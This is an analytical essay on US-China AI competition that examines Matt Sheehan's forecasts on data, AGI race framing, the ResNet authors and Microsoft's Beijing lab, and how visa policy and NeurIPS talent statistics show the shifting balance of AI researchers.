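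The Chinese government is trying to put this data to use. In 2020 it declared data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. It has since promoted exchanges where companies can trade datasets, and from 2024 it let companies record data as an asset in their accounts. The results so far illustrate Sheehan's distinction between quantity and quality. By 2025 Chinese local and provincial governments had published 478,205 open datasets, more than the 363,521 on the US government's data.gov a year later. But 85% of the data on China's open government platforms was incomplete in 2023, and the datasets for sale on local exchanges are often duplicates. The largest exchanges trade only a few billion yuan a year, in a market estimated at more than 200 billion.

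China seems most likely to have a data advantage in robotics. State-funded centres in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere employ people to train robots, which produces records of physical movement, and Chinese factories already use large numbers of industrial robots. This is close to what Sheehan meant by depth, except that the data comes from machines rather than shoppers. The advantage is mostly potential for now, because companies still have to capture, label and agree to share the data.

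So Sheehan's forecast was right about chips and too general about data, which lost its value mainly where everyone could get it.

### What the word "race" assumes

Calling AI a race between the United States and China assumes that both want the same thing, that a common measure shows who is ahead, and that one side's gain is the other's loss. The current version of this idea concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to a belief that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. AI companies make related arguments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI could soon help governments repress their citizens and change the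 balance of power.

Sheehan has criticised the "AI race" framing at least twice, on different grounds. In MacroPolo's 2018 essay on student visas, he warned the United States and China against an "arms race" mentality and objected to zero-sum thinking because their technology industries were closely intertwined. That argument has become harder to make since the export controls.

In 2025, Sheehan and Selina Xu, a technology analyst, appeared on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology. The host, Tristan Harris, began with the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when an American report credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range missiles but, by Harris's account, it had four. Xu argued that the Chinese government was not trying to build AGI, noting that the AI+ initiative never mentions it. Sheehan agreed that Beijing was mainly interested in applications. He argued that if a government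 short of chips wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI, it would concentrate them in one place rather than tell officials all over the country to put AI into hospitals and factories. He did not rule out a secret data centre somewhere in western China, and he named the founder of DeepSeek as an exception who does believe in AGI.

### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Johnson (2025) argued in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that Sheehan's side of this debate had misread the documents. In his view, Beijing treats frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as two parts of one strategy, so evidence that it is promoting the spread of AI is not evidence against its pursuit of frontier research. He pointed to an institute for general AI founded in Beijing in 2020 with support from the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology, and to a 2023 city policy that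 called for "exploring new paths toward AGI".

This answers the argument from scarcity only in part, because a government that wants both things still has to decide which gets the chips. Johnson's evidence is also much stronger for cities than for the central government. The Chinese term he translates as AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks was a safe reading in 2017. Where national documents did not use the term, Johnson inferred the goal from their language about agents and large models.

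Better evidence came in March 2026, when China's new Five-Year Plan called for exploring pathways to AGI and listed general-purpose models separately. Qian still describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", because the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI as a goal. She also found that many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from robots learning in the physical world, whereas American labs expect it to come from software that writes better software. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* found that China supports such robots both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley.

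Stated goals may matter less than this debate suggests. Qian reports that MiniMax, a company its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. An American laboratory would probably describe that as a step towards AI that improves itself. Other Chinese companies now state this ambition openly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though the article did not call for slowing down. His 2025 description therefore still fits national policy fairly well, but fits the companies less well than it did.

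### Who is ahead, and what the other side loses

Even if both countries wanted AGI, it would be hard to say who was winning. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, such as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) puts America ahead in large models and the software business around them, and China ahead in physical AI. An overall ranking would require deciding how much each area counts, just as an overall comparison of the two countries' data requires weighting its five dimensions.

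The assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss depends on whether AGI would bring lasting dominance. CNAS thinks it would not automatically, because a country would still have to find uses for AGI that were worth the cost. In an interview for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Sheehan doubted that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage", and said nuclear security specialists found the idea hard to accept. But he also said the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma.

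These two views are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that each country scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and that if only one races, it scores 4 and the other 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so both race and score 1 when they could have scored 3. Both would gain from an agreement to hold back if they could trust it, which would be impossible in a zero-sum game, where the total score never changes. Sheehan's admission weakens his 2025 argument a little, because a country with no interest in AGI would have no reason to race for it. The dilemma could still arise if each government believed that the other was racing.

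On the podcast, Sheehan thought a binding treaty was unrealistic in the short term because the two countries' security establishments deeply distrust each other. He proposed "safety in parallel", in which each country regulates AI for its own reasons and shares what it learns about controlling AI. On 20 November 2026, Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs notes that China's official record of their meeting adds little detail.

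## Who gains from shared research and Chinese talent

### ResNet and Microsoft's Beijing laboratory

In his October 2019 MacroPolo essay on American AI research in China, Sheehan tried to work out which country a single advance had helped, which should be possible if AI is a zero-sum race. His example was *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), usually called ResNet. By July 2019 other papers had cited it 25,256 times, making it the most-cited paper in any field over those five years.

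A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, and with more layers it can learn more complicated patterns. Beyond a certain depth, though, adding layers made networks perform worse, even on their own training images. The ResNet paper addressed this problem by adding shortcuts past small groups of layers. If a group receives an input x and should produce H(x), it learns only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and the shortcut adds x back. A group with nothing useful to add can learn to output zero, so extra layers do little harm. The ResNet team won two of the most important image-recognition contests of 2015, and DeepMind later used the technique in AlphaGo Zero.

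The four authors, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, were working or interning at Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA), which Microsoft founded in Beijing in 1998. All four had earned their degrees at Chinese universities (Kaiming He's doctorate was from Hong Kong), and none seems to have lived outside China before then. The laboratory had improved the Xbox's graphics and Microsoft's software for typing Chinese. It had also trained many people who went on to run China's technology industry, including Alibaba's chief technology officer and Baidu's president.

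By 2019 all four authors had left. Kaiming He joined Facebook in California. Zhang and Sun went to Megvii, which is on the US trade blacklist for its part in surveillance in Xinjiang, and Ren co-founded Momenta, a self-driving start-up in Beijing. Kaiming He now has tenure at MIT and a second post at Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese report on a Washington Post article by Damien Ma.

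Sheehan thought the whole field had gained, because the team put the paper online as soon as it won. Microsoft therefore had only a short head start, but it benefited for longer from a reputation that attracted the next graduates. The best-known author went to Facebook. Two others went to Megvii, which also benefited the Chinese police forces that buy its products. These benefits can't be totaled for each country, because better research at Facebook and better surveillance in Xinjiang can't be measured in the same unit.

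### Closing the laboratory in 2012

Sheehan was fairly sure that China's AI industry would have developed much later if Microsoft had never opened the laboratory. But nobody in Washington worried about Chinese AI when it opened in 1998, so he asked what would have happened if the US government had forced Microsoft to close it in 2012. By then, Kaiming He and Jian Sun had worked together for three years. They might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle and published ResNet there, and Sun might have stayed with American companies. They might also have gone to Baidu, which founded a deep-learning institute in 2013, or to a Chinese university. The worst case for the United States was that they would have joined a government or military laboratory that kept the result secret.

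He reached no verdict because the answer depends on where a few people would have gone and how secretive their next employer would have been. He had little data on either and asked for more research on both. Other evidence removes some of the uncertainty. By 2012 the laboratory had been training people for 14 years, and closing it would not have taken them back from Chinese companies. Very deep networks would probably have arrived soon anyway, since a group in Switzerland published a related method, highway networks, in May 2015, seven months before ResNet. Closing MSRA in 2012 would probably have changed the ResNet authors' careers more than the technology.

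In an interview with Welch and Schneider (2023) for *AI's Regulatory Future*, Sheehan said that ending joint research would not cut China off from the best results, because anyone with the skills, data and computing power can reproduce a published paper. That holds only while laboratories publish. Schneider bet in the interview that commercial pressure would prevail over the culture of openness, and The Economist wrote in March 2026 that America's leading talent was increasingly concentrated in secretive laboratories. When laboratories publish less, more of their knowledge can spread only through staff who move. A Singapore-based analyst quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) calls this knowledge the "tacit layer", and expects it to stop spreading as students and mid-career engineers find it harder to cross borders.

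### The 2018 essay on student visas

Sheehan had written about the movement of people in May 2018, when US embassies reportedly received orders to tighten visas for Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics and aviation. His MacroPolo essay cited older figures showing that the United States retained most Chinese students who earned PhDs there. Of those who graduated around 2003, 86% were still in the country ten years later, compared with 32% of South Koreans. Of the Chinese students who finished during the economic crisis of 2007 to 2009, 84% were still there five years later.

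Sheehan believed this was changing. A record 480,000 Chinese who had studied abroad went home in 2017, and China's education ministry estimated that 70% to 80% eventually returned. In a Purdue University survey, 57% of students planned to return to China after a few years in America, 9% planned to do so at once and 13% hoped to stay indefinitely. But the old figures cover people with doctorates, while the ministry's cover everyone who studied abroad, so the difference between them is weak evidence of a reversal. He acknowledged there was no comprehensive data on recent graduates.

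The return rate largely determines whom a visa ban would hurt. Suppose a researcher who trains in China is worth 1 to the Chinese industry, and one who trains in America and comes back is worth k. If a share p of students come back, each student who goes abroad is worth p × k to China on average. Keeping them at home hurts China only if p × k is greater than 1. If 75% return, a ban hurts China only if American training makes them at least a third more valuable. If 14% return, the training has to make them about seven times as valuable.

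Sheehan leaned towards the view that China would advance faster by keeping its top graduates, since its best universities had become very good and researchers everywhere could read new results online, but he called this far from settled. He also thought that US restrictions keeping such graduates in China might well have slowed the country if they had been imposed ten years earlier. This is harder to accept. American training did add more then, but so few PhDs went home that each would have had to be worth several researchers trained in China. America would also have lost the most in those years, because most of the graduates were staying in the United States.

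Sheehan proposed that the United States compete for the graduates. American politicians often talked of "stapling a green card" (permanent residence) to every science PhD. But several Chinese PhDs in Silicon Valley had told him that they stayed only until they got a green card, then went home knowing they could come back. He suggested stapling an H-1B instead, a temporary work visa capped at 85,000 a year and allotted by lottery when applications exceed the cap. Chinese citizens often needed around six years to get from an H-1B to a green card, which gave them a reason to stay that long. The United States has since moved in the opposite direction. In 2026 the Trump administration proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, as Stan reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

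### The Global AI Talent Tracker

Two years after the visa essay, Sheehan had figures for AI researchers specifically, from the Global AI Talent Tracker he built with Ishan Banerjee. The Paulson Institute (2020) announced the tracker on 9 June 2020. Sheehan and Banerjee sampled 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019 and looked up where each had studied and now worked. They used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin, so a Chinese teenager who went to college in California would count as American.

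American institutions employed nearly 60% of these researchers, according to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). Nearly a third of the sample had first degrees from China, but 56% of that group were in the United States and only 34% were still in China. Of the Chinese researchers who had completed graduate study in America, 88% had stayed to work and 10% had returned to China. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) had put the stay rate at 78%, but that estimate came from just 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed.

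A stay rate of 88% among top AI researchers is compatible with most Chinese students going home, because these researchers are a tiny part of the student population. If 20 of 1,000 students abroad become top AI researchers, and two of those 20 go home along with 735 of the other 980, the overall return rate is 74%. The tracker may also miss many of the engineers Sheehan met as a reporter, since someone who leaves Google to found a company in Beijing may well stop writing conference papers.

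### What would happen if every Chinese researcher left

MacroPolo used the data to estimate the effects of visa policy. If the United States withdrew visas from Chinese students alone, it would lose 32% of its top AI students, and the number in China would more than triple. In the most extreme scenario, every researcher from China leaves, including permanent residents, and the American lead over China shrinks by two-thirds. That scenario went well beyond the proposals of the time, which concerned students and recent graduates.

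Sheehan and Zhuang reported in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) that 59% of their sample worked at US institutions in 2019 and 11% at Chinese ones, a lead of 48 percentage points. Researchers from China made up 27% of those at US institutions, or about 16% of the whole sample. If they all moved to Chinese institutions, the US share would fall to 43% and China's would rise to 27%, cutting the lead to 16 points.

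MacroPolo assumed for this exercise that everyone would return to the country of their first degree. But researchers who had to leave America could also go to Britain, Canada or Singapore. If half of them went to China, the American lead would be 24 points. If none did, it would be 32 points, and the United States would have lost a third of its lead even though China gained no one.

### Who stayed after 2019, and who never came

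For the December 2025 follow-up, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 people in the original sample who had come from China and were at US institutions in 2019. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were in other countries. This is better evidence than the similar 88% figure from 2020, which was a snapshot, because it follows the same people through the pandemic, a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers (many of which collapsed) and talk of banning Chinese students. With only 100 people, the margin of error is about seven points either way.

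Some researchers matter more than others, which a headcount doesn't show. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon and returned in 2023 to found Moonshot AI. Its Kimi models are among the best anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them. Five of the others became professors at leading Chinese universities, where they can train people who may never need to go abroad.

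The larger change is among younger researchers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that researchers from China grew from 29% of the sample in 2019 to 47% in 2022. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to NeurIPS 2025 and found that 68% of authors with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China, up from about a third in 2019. Among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, 28% had returned home, up from 12% in 2019.

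The mass-departure scenario gives a very different result with these newer figures. The table uses Sheehan and Zhuang's shares for 2019 and 2022 and The Economist's for 2025. The 38% for 2022 is a Paulson Institute figure from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| NeurIPS year | Work at US institutions | Work at Chinese institutions | Share of the US group from China | US lead | US lead if that group all went to China |
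|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 27% | 48 points | 16 points |
| 2022 | 42% | 28% | 38% | 14 points | −18 points |
| 2025 | 32% | 37% | 35% | −5 points | −27 points |

So a mass departure that would have left America comfortably ahead in 2019 would have put it well behind by 2022. The exact shares are uncertain. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, gives 46% and 27% for 2022, and 34% and 41% for 2025. Ma and Yang covered more than 10,000 authors, using career histories that researchers enter on the conference's submission site. People who fill in their histories may not be typical, but The Economist's random sample of 600 papers also put China ahead.

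In Ma and Yang's data, almost all the top researchers at Chinese institutions took their first degree in China, while about two-thirds of those at American institutions took theirs outside the United States. Of all the researchers, 57% took their first degree in China and 69% of those work there, which comes to 39% of the total. Chinese institutions employ 41%. The same calculation for the United States gives 12% out of 34%. China has introduced a visa for scientists and large research grants to attract foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), but there were still 30 Chinese AI researchers in America for every American one in China.

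America has not run short of researchers, though China has added them faster. America's 34% share of the authors at NeurIPS 2025 would be about 8,700 people, while NeurIPS 2018 had fewer than 4,000 authors in total.

### How much one conference can measure

NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, so its 2025 authors are a much larger group than the one Sheehan and Banerjee studied. The Economist also suspected that NeurIPS papers overstate China's strength in AI, because Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion and Chinese companies are more open about their models, while many of America's best researchers work in laboratories that publish little. MacroPolo's 2019 charts counted researchers at MSRA in Beijing as American because Microsoft is an American company, a rule that would make ResNet, which was developed at MSRA, an entirely American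 achievement.

Other measures support the trend but not always the ranking. American papers at ICLR, another leading conference, outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021 but were barely ahead in 2025, according to The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China produced more PhDs in AI-related fields, but that the United States still had the top laboratories and the most advanced models.

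Another way to check is to look at who did the research at a successful Chinese company. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the affiliations of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American one, 31 of them for just a year. A Hoover Institution update (2026) covered seven papers and 356 authors, and found that a similar proportion, 145 of 271, had never left Chinese institutions.

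Zegart and Johnston also concluded that the United States fails to keep the researchers it trains. Their data cannot show this, because they looked only at people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. A Chinese researcher who stayed at Google could not be in the sample, so the sample does not contradict the 87 who stayed. Some of the career records also look wrong, placing DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, probably because the database mixed up records for people with the same name. The finding about home-trained researchers is more secure, since The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. That finding supports Sheehan's 2018 view that China had enough talent at home to keep up in many fields.

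### The security case for visa limits

Senator Marco Rubio welcomed the 2018 restrictions and called Chinese student visas "weapons" in a campaign to "cheat and steal". Sheehan replied that he knew dozens of Chinese graduate students who did neither. That is a fair answer to a claim about students in general, but a government worried about espionage has to consider the few who might spy. Laboratories have more secrets to steal as they publish less, and high stay rates don't protect those secrets, because someone working in California can still pass them on.

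Another argument involves no crime. Researchers who train in America can lawfully take their skills home, where they may help the police or the army as well as a start-up. At Megvii, good research quickly ended up in surveillance. Rising return rates strengthen this argument. When 12% of foreign-trained researchers went home, a ban would have hurt China only if American training made them at least about eight times as valuable to it. At 28%, the threshold is under four times.

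But America depends on the same people. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, seven of the first 11 researchers it named were born in China, according to a New York Times article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2025). Analysts told the newspaper that the benefits of hiring Chinese researchers far outweighed the risk of espionage. Their view is a judgement, since nobody has good figures for that risk, but the harm from losing such researchers is much easier to see.

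The espionage argument supports checks on particular people and tighter security inside laboratories better than it supports limits on everyone from China. A 2020 presidential proclamation tried to target a narrower group, barring Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military modernisation. Ma now wants the government to repeal it, and he and Yang name tighter visa rules as a likely reason that more Chinese researchers stay at home. Even narrow rules can deter people they don't cover. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to institutions in China. Sheehan had warned in 2018 that applicants who feared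 losing a visa from one year to the next would stay in China.
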